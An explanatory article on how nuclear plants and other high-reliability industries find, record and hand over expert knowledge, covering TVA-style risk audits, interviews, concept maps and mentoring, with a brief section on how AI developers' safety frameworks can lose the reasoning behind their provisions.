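# Knowledge retention and handover programs in nuclear power and other high-reliability industries, and their use for AI safety policies

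## What are knowledge retention programs, and why did nuclear power build them?

A knowledge retention program is an organized effort to find, record and pass on knowledge that would otherwise be lost when people leave or change jobs. Nuclear operators began setting up such programs around 2000. A full program combines audits of who knows what, structured interviews with experts, mentoring pairs, planned handovers from one job holder to the next, and written records of the reasons behind safety limits. Similar efforts exist in spaceflight, offshore oil and other high-reliability industries, which organize their work to make failures rare because a single failure can be catastrophic.

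Knowledge retention programs exist because a nuclear plant outlasts the people who work on it. Plants are typically designed to run for 30 to 60 years originally, according to the 2022 *Guide to Knowledge Management Strategies and Approaches in Nuclear Energy Organizations* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Many operators plan to run their plants for longer, in some cases for 80 years. The whole life cycle, from design and construction through decommissioning, can exceed a century. Someone who joins at 25 and retires at 65 will see at most half of an 80-year operating life.

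Plants lose knowledge through retirement, and also because each phase of a plant's life employs different people. The IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, a methodology report from 2017, describes this turnover between phases as the most evident way to lose essential knowledge. Designers move on to other projects once construction starts, and construction crews leave before the plant produces power. Many of them never worked for the operator. The commissioning team, which tests every major system before startup, learns how the equipment behaves under conditions that rarely recur in normal operation. Operators may need that experience to diagnose a fault decades later, after the team has dispersed. Paper and computer records age too, as information systems and storage formats change.

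### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has already recorded in a usable form, such as a procedure, drawing, equipment specification or database. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not written down and may be unable to state in full.

The IAEA places a middle category, implicit knowledge, between explicit and tacit knowledge. An operator who recognizes the early symptoms of a malfunction may never have described them, but could do so if asked. The same operator may also recognize that a set of readings doesn't make sense before being able to say why, and questioning can't turn that ability into a complete set of instructions. Practitioners usually call both kinds of knowledge tacit. The difference matters in practice because an interviewer can write down the first kind, but a successor has to acquire the second by working next to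 the person who has it, which the IAEA guide warns can take several years.

Undocumented knowledge matters most where few people hold it. Control Global's *Capturing and implementing undocumented knowledge*, an account of work at the Electric Power Research Institute (a power industry research body), says this is usually the case with old and complex systems. Young engineers are unlikely to have studied or worked with such old technology, so the one or two colleagues who understand it have no natural successors.

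### Know-how, current state and know-why

Discussions of "losing knowledge" often conflate three things that differ in what the knowledge is about, regardless of whether anyone has written it down.

Know-how is the ability to do a task. A steamfitter foreman at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power producer owned by the US government, could detect corrosion inside feedwater pipes by tapping them with a wrench and listening for a particular sound. Fortune's *How to plug your company's brain drain* (2006) gives this as an example of knowledge that is nearly indescribable, so the TVA had a younger engineer shadow him.

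Knowledge of the current state covers facts such as which valves are shut, which pump is out for repair, and which temporary modifications are still in place. Without it, even a highly skilled technician can make a dangerous mistake. Plants maintain it through configuration control, a set of processes that keep the arrangement of the plant's systems within design limits during both operation and shutdown. Most of this knowledge is explicit and goes out of date within hours, so the risk of losing it is greatest at shift changes, and retirements hardly affect it.

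Know-why is knowing the reason for a rule, a limit or a design feature. Suppose engineers want to replace an analogue controller from the 1970s with a digital one that reacts faster. They need to know whether the old device was slow because nobody could then build a quicker one, or because the designers wanted a delay so that brief disturbances would not shut the reactor down. The drawings show the delay but not the reason for it. Such replacements are common, and the IAEA guide singles out digital instrumentation and control as a case where an operator has to understand the existing design basis, meaning the functions the safety equipment must perform and the assumptions behind them. The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* likewise says that anyone who changes a plant must fully understand the design intent and must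 not compromise it.

These kinds of knowledge also differ in how their loss comes to light. Missing know-how tends to become apparent when someone attempts the task and fails. A wrong belief about the current state can cause an accident the same night. Missing know-why can go unnoticed for decades, because a crew can obey a limit without understanding it. The gap appears only when someone proposes to change the limit or meets a situation that its authors did not foresee, and by then the people who could have explained it may be dead. A program aimed at one kind of knowledge may do little for the others. A good apprentice of the foreman would learn to hear corrosion without learning how thin a pipe wall may safely become, or who set that figure and why.

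### How the industry came to build the programs

The age profile of the nuclear workforce reflects when the plants were built. Utilities built most of today's plants in the 1970s and 1980s, and the industry then grew very little, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. A plant that hires most of its staff within a few years can expect most of them to leave within a few years of each other. The first generation began to leave in large numbers in the late 1990s, while fewer students were choosing nuclear subjects.

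Economic pressure made the problem worse. The IAEA's *Knowledge Management for Nuclear Industry Operating Organizations* (2006) describes how electricity market deregulation pushed operators to cut salary costs, research facilities and support for universities. Governments made cuts too. The US Department of Energy, for example, reduced its federal staff from 13,640 in 1995 to 10,027 in 2000, according to an IAEA paper prepared in 2001. Over those five years the share of its employees eligible to retire rose from 6 to 11 percent, and the paper projected that another 34 percent would become eligible in the next five. But countries that had kept building plants, and so kept hiring, reported few worries about an ageing workforce.

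The TVA was among the first to act. Around 1999, it concluded that 30 percent of its workforce, some 4,000 people, could retire within five years, according to Nextgov's *Knowledge retention helps agencies retain employees' expertise*. The figure covered the whole company, which ran coal plants and hydroelectric dams as well as three nuclear plants. In response, the TVA set up a program to score each position by how critical its holder's knowledge was and how soon that person would leave, and then choose a way to pass the knowledge on. Fortune reported in 2006 that the manufacturer John Deere, the oil company Chevron and the World Bank had adopted many of the TVA's methods.

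The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006) found that a third of the workforce could still retire within five years, although 6,701 employees had left since early 1998 and the company had hired only 4,723. Eligibility to retire is evidently a poor guide to when people leave. The human resources department also told the inspectors that its assessments had found less knowledge at risk than it had expected, with the greatest risk in specialized technical positions and problem-solving strategies. Jerry Landon, a TVA program manager, told Nextgov that many of the nuclear engineers knew the same things, but expertise in how river water corrodes pipes was scarce. "You don't necessarily need to build the entire encyclopedia," he said. A forecast that a third of the staff may leave therefore overstates the knowledge at stake, since their colleagues share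 most of it, and doesn't identify which knowledge is irreplaceable.

In June 2002 the IAEA held a meeting of senior officials on managing nuclear knowledge, and on 20 September its General Conference, the yearly assembly of member states, adopted a resolution with a section on the subject. The section, in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Agency's Activities Related to Nuclear Science, Technology and Applications* (2002), calls preserving nuclear knowledge vital to safe use of the technology and notes that the need arises whether or not the industry expands. The General Conference asked the IAEA's secretariat to give the subject more attention "within available resources", to help member states preserve nuclear education and training, and to report back a year later, but it placed no duty on plant operators.

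The IAEA built its nuclear knowledge management program on that resolution. An IAEA paper for the 2003 conference expanded the idea of nuclear knowledge from documents and data to include what scientists, engineers and technicians know. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, told the same conference that managing nuclear knowledge should include succession planning and maintaining the safety case, the documented argument that a reactor is safe to operate. His proposal covered know-why as well as staffing, and the 2002 resolution had not mentioned know-why.

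The IAEA then published practical guidance, starting with a report on the ageing workforce and the transfer of knowledge to the next generation. In 2006 it published two more reports, one on knowledge management in operating organizations and one on managing the risk of knowledge loss. The 2017 methodology report updates the second. From 2004 the agency also sent teams of experts to advise individual organizations, and it drew on more than 15 years of this work for its 2022 guide. By February 2024 it had trained 1,139 professionals in week-long courses. According to a disclaimer in the guides, their advice is expert opinion, not recommendations agreed by member states. Experienced practitioners' opinions about good practice are weaker evidence than a measured comparison between plants with and without a program would be.

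### The workforce in 2025 and 2026

The age imbalance that prompted the programs persists. In a December 2025 report, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the IAEA, found 1.7 nuclear workers approaching retirement for every young worker entering the field, compared with 1.2 in the economy as a whole. The imbalance may well be worse than this worldwide figure in countries with old reactor fleets. Across the entire energy sector, advanced economies have 2.4 workers near retirement for each one under 25, while in emerging and developing economies the two groups are about equal. *Sustainability Through Capacity Building*, the IAEA's account of a July 2024 conference, reports that about a third of the existing nuclear workforce is expected to retire by 2033.

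Unlike in 2002, the industry now expects to grow. *Four million workers won't be enough without the right leaders* (Leslie, 2026) reports that 39 countries have backed a declaration to triple nuclear capacity, and cites an IAEA estimate that the industry will need four million professionals by 2050. The expansion has already begun in Britain, where early results of a national assessment show that the combined civil and defence workforce grew from 83,000 people in 2023 to more than 100,000 in 2025 (Langford, 2026, *Nuclear workforce passes a hundred thousand across sectors*). On those numbers, at least one in six British nuclear workers joined the sector within two years.

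In 2000, many experts had no successor because their employers were not hiring. In a growing industry, an expert has plenty of potential successors, but they compete for the same few years of the expert's time. Leslie notes that many people who led the last major wave of construction have already retired or soon will. In some countries, such a group dispersed without passing on its skills. After a long pause in building, those countries had to re-establish their ability to construct large nuclear plants, which was slow and expensive.

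### Safety frameworks at AI developers

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A typical framework names a few areas of danger, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and describes the level of capability in each that would call for stronger precautions. It also sets out how and when the company will test its models. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company commits to measures such as tighter security against theft of the model, restrictions on its use, or a delay to its release. Each commitment, threshold or procedure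 in a framework is a provision, and companies revise these from time to time.

Only a few people may know the reasons for a provision. Suppose that a framework requires a new round of tests whenever the computing power used to train a model has grown fourfold. The authors may have chosen four because of an estimate of how fast capabilities were rising that year, the number of tests the staff could manage, or a compromise between two teams. A small group usually works out such points in meetings, draft comments and chat messages, and the published text need not repeat the argument. Some of the reasoning is also too sensitive to circulate widely, since a full explanation of a threshold for biological weapons would have to describe which kinds of help bring an attacker closer to success. If the authors then change jobs, the provision stays in force, and their successors have to decide whether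 four is still the right number without knowing why their predecessors chose it.

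## How does a nuclear plant find the knowledge it is about to lose?

A critical-knowledge audit scores staff or positions by how hard their knowledge is to replace and how soon it may be lost. The TVA built its program around one. Its nuclear group adopted the method in 2000 and the rest of the company by 2003, according to *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2008). Ed Boyles helped create the method as a TVA manager and worked on more than 20 IAEA projects after retiring in 2005. The IAEA described the audit for other operators in a 2006 guide with the same title, which calls it a knowledge loss risk assessment.

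### Two scores from 1 to 5

The audit gives every employee two scores. The attrition risk factor measures how soon the person will probably leave, and the position risk factor how hard it would be to replace what the person knows. These are the criteria in the IAEA's 2017 report:

| Score | Attrition risk factor: projected departure | Position risk factor: what the holder knows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical and unique knowledge, specific to the site or organization, whose loss could significantly affect safety or reliability. Nobody has written it down, a successor needs 3 to 5 years of training and experience, and no replacement is ready. |
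| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical knowledge, with limited duplication at other plants or some documentation. A successor needs 2 to 4 years of focused training and experience. |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, systematized knowledge that exists in documents or among other people on site. Recruits are generally available and need 1 to 2 years of training. |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Knowledge that clear, current procedures cover, or that is not critical to the plant's mission. Training takes less than a year. |
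| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common knowledge. Recruits who already have it are easy to find and need little extra training. |

A plant can use an employee's age and length of service to estimate when they will leave, or it can ask them. The TVA asked its employees in a voluntary questionnaire. *Knowledge Retention*, TVA's overview of the program, reports that about 80 percent completed it and that staff increasingly understood that their answers would be used for workforce planning, not for decisions about individuals. Asking helps because many people don't leave when they become eligible to retire. It does little to predict resignations, since few people announce years ahead that they will take another job.

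The employee's manager sets the position factor and has to consider unofficial roles as well as the job description. For example, an engineer may be the person everyone calls when a pump fails during an outage (a planned shutdown for refuelling and maintenance), even though the job description doesn't mention it.

It is easy to confuse how important a specialist's expertise is with how rare it is. *Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment* (Kosilov, 2011) describes two specialists. One was the only person who could work out why a wire or cable had failed. The other dealt with vibration, fatigue and fracture in the reactor containments, piping and fuel racks of every plant in the fleet, but shared most of that expertise with two colleagues. The first specialist's departure would have left the larger gap, even though the second job sounds more important.

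### From scores to priorities

Multiplying the two factors gives a total risk factor between 1 and 25, which the IAEA divides into four bands:

| Total | Priority | What managers should do |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | High priority | Act immediately: draw up a knowledge retention plan and a dated plan for replacing the person, including training and time alongside the current holder |
| 16–19 | Priority | Plan how and when to replace the person, covering recruitment, training and shadowing |
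| 10–15 | High importance | Look ahead to how the plant will fill the position and cover the work |
| 1–9 | Important | Recognize what the position does and determine whether it needs a replacement |

The 25 possible pairs of scores are spread unevenly across the four bands. Three fall in the top band, one in the second, six in the third and 15 in the lowest. The second band contains only 4 × 4 because no other product of two whole numbers from 1 to 5 lies between 16 and 19.

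A plan from the TVA's Sequoyah plant, which the IAEA reprints as an example, covers an employee in the top band, a mechanical engineer who analysed the plant's piping with a program called T-Pipe. Only Sequoyah used T-Pipe, and few other people knew it well. The position scored 4 and the engineer's expected departure scored 5, which multiplied to a total of 20. If a manager had judged the position to be a 3, the total would have been 15, two bands lower, and the case would not have counted as urgent.

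The supervisor, who drew up the plan in November 2004, first listed who else could do the work. One colleague was already learning T-Pipe, a second knew something about it, and two people at the corporate office had used it in the past. The supervisor estimated that a graduate engineer could become proficient in about six months, but would need two years on the job to respond quickly to urgent questions. The plan then gave each action an owner and usually a date:

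- By December 2004, the department would choose a replacement, and managers would write mentoring and training goals into performance reviews.
- By July 2005, the section manager would recruit and hire someone, and the departing engineer would assemble a reference library of handbooks, procedures, criteria and processes.
- By September 2005, the replacement would take a course on piping analysis from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and complete the qualification for the job.
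- Throughout, the replacement would learn T-Pipe from the engineer, since no outside course covered it, and do trial tasks under his direction.

The site vice president reviewed the plan nine days after the supervisor prepared it. The plan is concrete enough that its weaknesses are easy to see. It allowed ten months for qualification when full competence would take two years, although the colleague chosen as the replacement had a head start. It also dealt almost entirely with know-how. The reference library would hold the criteria a pipe must meet, but nobody was assigned to record why those values were chosen.

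### Testing the formula

The TVA's own results show how the formula behaves across a whole company. Kosilov reports how many people had each pair of scores in 2007. The bold cells are in the top band.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition 5 | 29 | 65 | 141 | **3** | **1** |
| Attrition 4 | 75 | 197 | 468 | 34 | **8** |
| Attrition 3 | 81 | 210 | 491 | 41 | 6 |
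| Attrition 2 | 69 | 180 | 473 | 27 | 3 |
| Attrition 1 | 1,175 | 2,724 | 5,059 | 226 | 30 |

The cells add up to 11,816 people. Only 12, or 0.1 percent, scored 20 or more. Another 34 people scored 16, and 724 fell in the third band. The remaining 93 percent were in the lowest band. The formula works well as a filter because it reduces a worry about thousands of retirements to a list short enough for managers to deal with person by person.

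But the formula also misses most of the people whose knowledge is hardest to replace. It placed only nine of the 48 employees with a position factor of 5 in the top band. Thirty of the 48 had an attrition factor of 1, so their total was 5 × 1 = 5, the same as for someone with common skills who is about to retire. These 30 ranked below 674 people in the third band whose position factor was only 2 or 3, many of whom had colleagues with the same knowledge.

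Multiplying the position factor by the attrition factor can understate the risk of losing an expert, because in practice the attrition factor mostly measures how close someone is to retirement. A 40-year-old expert with an attrition factor of 1, which implies at least five more years in the job, can still fall ill, be promoted or join another company next month. The IAEA therefore asks for a retention plan for every employee with a position factor of 5, whatever the total. *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009) gives the same instruction. A plant that copies the formula without this instruction can leave some of these employees without a plan. At the TVA in 2007, following it would have raised the number of plans from 12 to 51, still less than half a percent of the people scored.

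A similar problem remains for people with a position factor of 4. By the IAEA's criteria, their successors need two to four years of training. But an employee in this group reaches a total of 20 only when the attrition factor is 5, which means a departure within about two years. The second band, which calls for recruitment and shadowing, begins one year earlier. If the training takes the full four years, both bands begin too late. In 2007, the TVA had 331 employees with a position factor of 4, and 226 of them had a total of 4.

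South Africa's Koeberg plant has closed both gaps. *Knowledge Loss Risk Management*, a standard that the plant's owner, Eskom, revised in August 2023, requires an interview and a mitigation plan for anyone with a total of at least 11 or a position factor of at least 3. Koeberg's position factor has a maximum of 4, and managers find it on a grid that combines how unique and how critical the knowledge is. A 3 requires very significant knowledge that takes two to four years to acquire, so it is close to a 4 on the IAEA's scale.

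Koeberg's first condition is redundant. A position factor of 2 can produce a total of at most 10, so nobody can reach 11 without a position factor of 3 or more. In effect, the plant decides who needs a plan from their knowledge alone, and the expected departure date affects only how quickly managers must act. This seems the better design, because managers can judge what a person knows today more reliably than when that person will leave.

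### When managers misjudge who is irreplaceable

Every version of the audit depends on someone's opinion of how rare a colleague's knowledge is. Managers tend to give their best performers a position factor of 5. The IAEA warns that good performance does not justify a high score, since several others may be able to do an outstanding employee's job.

Plant managers at the TVA marvelled at how well a systems engineer, whom the TVA calls Ron, understood several critical systems, and they worried about losing him. When the TVA looked more closely, it found two or three other engineers for each system who knew it nearly as well. Managers can easily overestimate how much they depend on one engineer, because they see who solves a problem but have less occasion to find out who else could have solved it.

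To correct such ratings, the IAEA advises the whole management team to review the scores together and change any that are based on performance. A manager from another department may know of a second person with the same expertise. The review is less likely to catch the opposite error. If a supervisor doesn't realize that a quiet specialist is the only one who understands an old relay, managers from other departments probably won't either. The IAEA bases its advice on experience and gives no figures for how many scores these reviews change.

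Splitting the position factor into its parts also helps, because a single score for "critical and unique" obscures the difference between a critical position and an individual's unique knowledge. After trying the method, the South Ukraine plant concluded that it had to distinguish the two. Control room operators hold critical positions, but the plant had trained reserves, fully defined procedures and a systematic training program, so the audit mattered less for them. The audit was urgent in the technical support departments, which lacked clear procedures and had many experts who each knew a particular system.

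### The shorter form

A full audit with follow-up interviews takes time from the people a plant can least spare, so the IAEA also offers a self-assessment. A manager gives its two forms to an employee who has announced a departure or transfer. The first form has a dozen questions on topics such as regular meetings, emergency and outage roles, unfinished tasks, and approvals that someone else will have to take over. The second covers one to five major tasks in more detail. The manager then uses the answers to decide whether further work is needed.

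Most of the first form is about the current state of the job. Only one of its questions is directly about skills and knowledge that would be hard to replace. Unlike the full interview, the form has no questions about early signs of equipment failure, diagnostic shortcuts or past errors. Neither the form nor the interview includes a question about why a limit or procedure exists.

There is also no trained interviewer to notice what the employee has left out. Boyles and colleagues caution that some critical steps become so ingrained that the person who performs them may not recognize them as critical, and they advise a more detailed review where necessary. Some employees also believe they have nothing valuable to share. Such an expert would return a nearly empty form, and a busy manager could easily conclude that little knowledge is at risk.

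The form may also come too late to prepare a successor. An employee who has given notice may have a few weeks left, while a successor to a position with a factor of 5 needs three to five years of training and experience. The self-assessment is a reasonable way to avoid dropping tasks when someone changes jobs, but it is a poor substitute for an audit that starts years earlier.

### What the audits found

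The longest published series comes from Palo Verde, a plant with three reactors in Arizona. It began yearly assessments in 2009, covering all employees and key contractors. Managers rated each person's knowledge from 1 to 5 for uniqueness and again for criticality, which allowed them to flag people who were nowhere near retirement. The IAEA reports the counts, from which the shares follow:

| Year | Employees | High risk | Share | Medium risk | Share |
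|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,441 | 10 | 0.4% | 26 | 1.1% |
| 2010 | 2,410 | 36 | 1.5% | 37 | 1.5% |
| 2011 | 2,377 | 28 | 1.2% | 49 | 2.1% |
| 2012 | 2,277 | 24 | 1.1% | not available | – |
| 2013 | 2,254 | 20 | 0.9% | 45 | 2.0% |

The number of high-risk employees more than tripled in the second year, although the workforce shrank slightly. Managers probably applied the scales differently once they had some practice, since it is unlikely that 26 more people became irreplaceable within twelve months. If so, the first year's figure was too low.

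The later decline from 36 to 20 is just as hard to interpret. Employees with a high-risk rating had to have an action plan, which may have spread their knowledge to others. But the count would also fall if those employees had left and taken their knowledge with them. To tell these explanations apart, a plant would have to follow each person on the list and record whether a successor had qualified before the expert left.

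ČEZ, the Czech power company, identified about 80 holders of unique knowledge at each of its two nuclear plants, Temelín and Dukovany. At a plant with as many employees as Palo Verde had in 2009, 80 people would be about 3.3 percent of the staff, eight times the share of TVA employees with a position factor of 5. The companies were counting different things, so the gap probably doesn't mean that Czech nuclear workers are eight times as hard to replace. ČEZ kept one list of experts at risk and another of the knowledge itself, and scored each item for uniqueness, risk of loss and future usefulness. Scoring future usefulness, which the TVA's formula does not do, can keep a plant from preserving expertise in equipment it is about to scrap.

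The South Ukraine plant found 30 key experts among 1,275 people in three departments, or 2.4 percent. The share was highest in instrumentation and control, at 3.2 percent (20 of 625). Kozloduy in Bulgaria assigned corrective measures to 58 of 225 employees, or 26 percent, but its program had focused on experts who were ageing or about to leave, which helps explain the higher share. Only five of the 58 needed urgent action, such as the immediate choice of a successor.

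Kozloduy also changed how the risk is calculated. It rates planned or unplanned resignation, the position, and the person's expertise from 0 to 10, and its software converts these ratings into a percentage. In one printout, an expert in measurement has a risk of 89.82% and the chief expert on nuclear safety for the two working reactors has a risk of 83.62%. The managers' ratings are not precise enough to justify two decimal places. Whichever formula a plant uses, small differences in the result are a weak reason to prioritize one person over another.

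### The competence matrix

Scoring individuals can't reveal knowledge that nobody on the staff has, so the IAEA also recommends a method that starts from the work. Managers list the processes that serve the organization's goals and the competences each process requires. They then draw up a matrix of competences against employees, mark who has which, and compare the number of people needed with the number available. Repeating the comparison without the people who will soon leave shows which competences will soon be short of people.

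The IAEA's example is a small unit that runs a full-scope simulator, a replica control room for training operators. It has five employees. One is about to retire, another will move in four months, and a third, an expert with three of the five competences, will move in six. Counting the marks in the matrix before and after the three departures gives the following:

| Competence | People needed | Available now | Available after departures |
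|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Turbine | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Electrical | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Licensing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Instrumentation and control | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The IAEA's printed version of the matrix covers only five people but still contains a miscount. It shows one person still available for the reactor, although both employees with that competence are among those leaving.

The unit already lacks all three of the instrumentation and control specialists it needs. An audit of individuals would miss this gap because there is nobody to score. The matrix also shows that the expert's move will reduce three competences at once. Managers could overlook this if they followed the IAEA's simplifying assumption that each person covers one competence. Key experts often cover several, which gives a plant a useful reserve but makes their departure a larger loss.

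By a stricter test, the electrical row also needs attention, even though the unit needs one person and will still have one. Under a 2020 IAEA guide to mapping competences, a critical competence is a possible gap if only one person has it. According to the guide, organizations mostly estimate existing competences from performance reviews. Relying on these reviews may again confuse doing a job well with being the only one who can do it.

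A matrix is most useful for routine operations and maintenance, where managers can list the tasks in advance. Research, design and emergencies regularly produce problems that no existing process describes. For these areas, the 2020 guide advises managers to start with the fields where new problems are most likely, study what made past projects succeed, and identify the people who connect specialists from different fields.

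Know-why is hard to capture in a matrix for much the same reason. It belongs to no regular task, so it gets no column unless someone thinks to add one. The people who have it may also be designers outside the company. Koeberg's standard applies the audit to outside suppliers as well as staff, so the audit can identify some of these people if they are still working.

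## How is an expert's knowledge drawn out and passed to a successor?

After an audit identifies an expert whom the plant can't easily replace, managers usually interview the expert to find out what they know, then pair them with a successor to pass on what an interview can't capture.

### The elicitation interview

In an elicitation interview, a trained interviewer uses prepared questions to draw out what an expert knows. According to the IAEA, a psychologist from the training centre led the interviews at the South Ukraine plant, and a simulator instructor mapped the experts' knowledge. The TVA interviewed each expert and that expert's supervisor. An outsider can ask basic questions that might embarrass a colleague to ask, but must know enough about the work to follow the answers. *Protocols for CTA*, a manual on cognitive task analysis (a family of methods for studying the thinking behind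 skilled work), therefore treats reading the field's manuals and technical reports as an essential first step.

The TVA and the IAEA divide the questions into the same four groups. The IAEA's list includes questions along these lines:

| Group | What the interviewer asks |
|---|---|
| General | If you had one day left to brief your replacement, what would you cover? What did you learn the hard way? What do colleagues come to you for? |
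| Tasks | Which equipment and special tools do you have to know how to test, repair or operate? In what order would you teach them to a newcomer? |
| Facts | Where are the spare parts, drawings and design calculations? Whom do you call for advice, a permission or an urgent repair? |
| Pattern recognition | Which signs warn you that a machine is about to fail? Which sounds or readings seem alarming but are routine? Which past errors could happen again? |

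Experts leave out skills that anyone in their trade would have, and they refer to existing lists instead of repeating them. Several questions overlap on purpose, because different wording may remind the expert of something they forgot the first time. The interviewer also asks experts not to explain how they do things yet. The first interview is meant to produce a list that briefly notes, for each major item, how important it is, whether anyone has written it down, who else knows it and how long it takes to learn.

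The TVA called the entries on such a list "knowledge loss items". Managers shortened the list by considering how much each item mattered, how soon the TVA would lose it, how hard it would be to pass on, and what it would cost to recover later. The remedy was often simple. An employee whom the TVA calls Donna had for years been the expert on several annual reports. She already kept detailed files, checklists and precedents, so she only had to give them to her successor and explain them. The TVA also points out that if only one person can still repair an old machine, replacing the machine may make more sense than finding that person a successor.

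Other items were harder to pass on. The foreman who could hear corrosion in feedwater pipes coached several colleagues, and the TVA kept a video of him performing several of his tests. A video can show where he struck the pipe and with which wrench, but viewers would still need practice, preferably with him beside them, to hear the difference between a good pipe and one thinned by corrosion.

### The critical decision method

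General questions often fail to bring out knowledge that an expert uses without noticing. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) reports that medical experts who explain a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70 percent of the decisions it requires. Most of this knowledge comes from experience, and experts apply it largely unconsciously.

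The critical decision method avoids the problem by focusing on one real event. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 during a project with fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to *Critical Decision Method* on Gary Klein's website. The interviewer asks the expert for an unusual incident, since a routine day calls for few difficult judgments, and they go through it several times. The expert first tells the whole story. They then put the events on a timeline and mark the points where the expert's view of the situation changed. On a further pass, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, suspected and decided at these points.

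Suppose an operator once stopped a pump shortly before its bearing failed. If an interviewer asks how she knew to stop it, she may answer that it sounded wrong. If they then go through the preceding ten minutes minute by minute, she may remember two signs that a successor can learn to look for: the motor had been drawing slightly more current, and the noise changed only when a second pump started.

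Health researchers have used the method widely. The systematic review *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* found it in 36 studies, more than any other method of eliciting knowledge. In one of the best-known studies, summarized by Zehnder and colleagues, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed expert nurses in neonatal intensive care about babies with early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the signs that had led the nurses to correct diagnoses, 36 percent appeared in neither the medical literature nor training materials. The missing signs included poor muscle tone, swelling and what the nurses called "sick eyes", and educators later added them to textbooks and training materials.

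The result shows how much a profession can leave out of its own documents, even on a common and deadly condition. But the new signs may not all be reliable, because the nurses were describing cases they had judged correctly, and they knew how those cases had ended. A sign they remembered from a sick baby may also be common in healthy ones.

A later study of a different disease partly addressed this weakness. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed nurses at three hospitals about necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a newborn's bowel. Managers had nominated 14 of the nurses as experts, and these 14 averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care. Another five had one to three years of experience. Each nurse first described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers then asked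 for a false alarm and for a case she had missed or mistaken for something else.

The timelines contained 117 points at which a nurse's assessment changed, or 3.8 per incident. Two people separately coded a fifth of these points. They agreed well on which signs the nurses noticed (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect) but less well on what the nurses then did (0.50).

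Nursing textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones. Almost every early sign can have a harmless cause when it occurs alone, so a nurse who had memorized the list would still not know when to worry. The interviews produced a more useful scheme. One or two early digestive signs, such as a growing belly, make an experienced nurse suspicious. If at least two of them occur with signs of infection, such as a change in colour, she will usually alert a doctor or the nurse in charge. Any late sign, such as a hard abdomen, calls for immediate attention.

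Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses, and suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn these strategies. If so, the interviews recorded knowledge that was common among nurses even though the books lacked it, and no hospital would have lost it when one expert left. Alternatively, the interviews may have missed whatever the experts did better. The comparison group of five nurses is too small to show which explanation is right.

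The method takes a lot of time. Each session lasted one and a half to two hours, so covering a single disease with 19 nurses took 28 to 38 hours, not counting transcription and coding. A plant needs far less time to record one expert's judgment on one system, but it can't do this for everything the expert knows.

Some evidence suggests that the effort improves teaching. In surgery, experts described 22 percent more steps on average when guided by prompts from cognitive task analysis. Zehnder and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which training based on such analysis had an effect of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught this way would outperform about 81 percent of the comparison group. These figures concern how well people learn a task from improved material while experts are still available to help prepare it, not how well an organization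 copes after its expert has left. Zehnder and colleagues add that most studies describe their interviews too briefly for anyone to repeat them, and that the results depend on who counts as an expert.

### Concept maps

A transcript of several long interviews is hard to use. A concept map condenses it into a diagram of ideas in boxes, joined by labelled lines that show how they are related. For example, a line labelled "trips" might run from low oil pressure to a pump, and one labelled "cools" from the pump to a heat exchanger. The expert can then correct any missing or mistaken links, which is easier than checking fifty pages of text.

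Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, used concept maps to prepare lessons for young employees. Its working groups typically included knowledge managers, an IT specialist and a psychologist. Each group drafted preliminary maps, asked the experts to draw their own, and filmed interviews about undocumented points. The group and the experts then combined everything into a common map and a multimedia module, which experts reviewed for missing material. In 2012 and 2013, five research organizations identified more than 300 people with critical and unique knowledge and produced nine pilot modules. One module can draw on several experts, but a company probably still has to be selective. Kozloduy was even more selective, planning measures for 58 employees but assigning a full map to only one and partial maps to the nine in the second most urgent group.

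Rosatom's researchers also had to describe each research topic in a set form, which covers know-why better than the IAEA's interview questions do. They had to give the history of the work, the problem, the possible solutions, the solution they selected, and their criteria for selecting it. A later engineer can then check whether the criteria still apply. An interviewer at a plant could also ask about rejected alternatives and selection criteria, which should add only minutes per limit or design feature.

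### Mentoring, shadowing and overlap

In mentoring, an experienced employee works with a less experienced one over an extended period, usually outside the line of command. A 2022 IAEA guide to mentoring and coaching recommends formal pairs with agreed goals when an organization wants to pass on particular knowledge. Informal pairs often have more trust and flexibility, but they do little to ensure that the mentee learns anything specific.

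According to the guide, developing a reactor operator takes 5 to 7 years, a shift supervisor 7 to 10, and a senior engineer who designs and evaluates safety upgrades more than 10. Most of that time goes into training and ordinary work, and a mentor helps the mentee make sense of both. For example, a new engineer who designs changes to the plant may work closely with an experienced colleague until he can handle the process alone. Such work is also a good opportunity to pass on know-why, because a proposal to change something raises the question of why it is the way it is.

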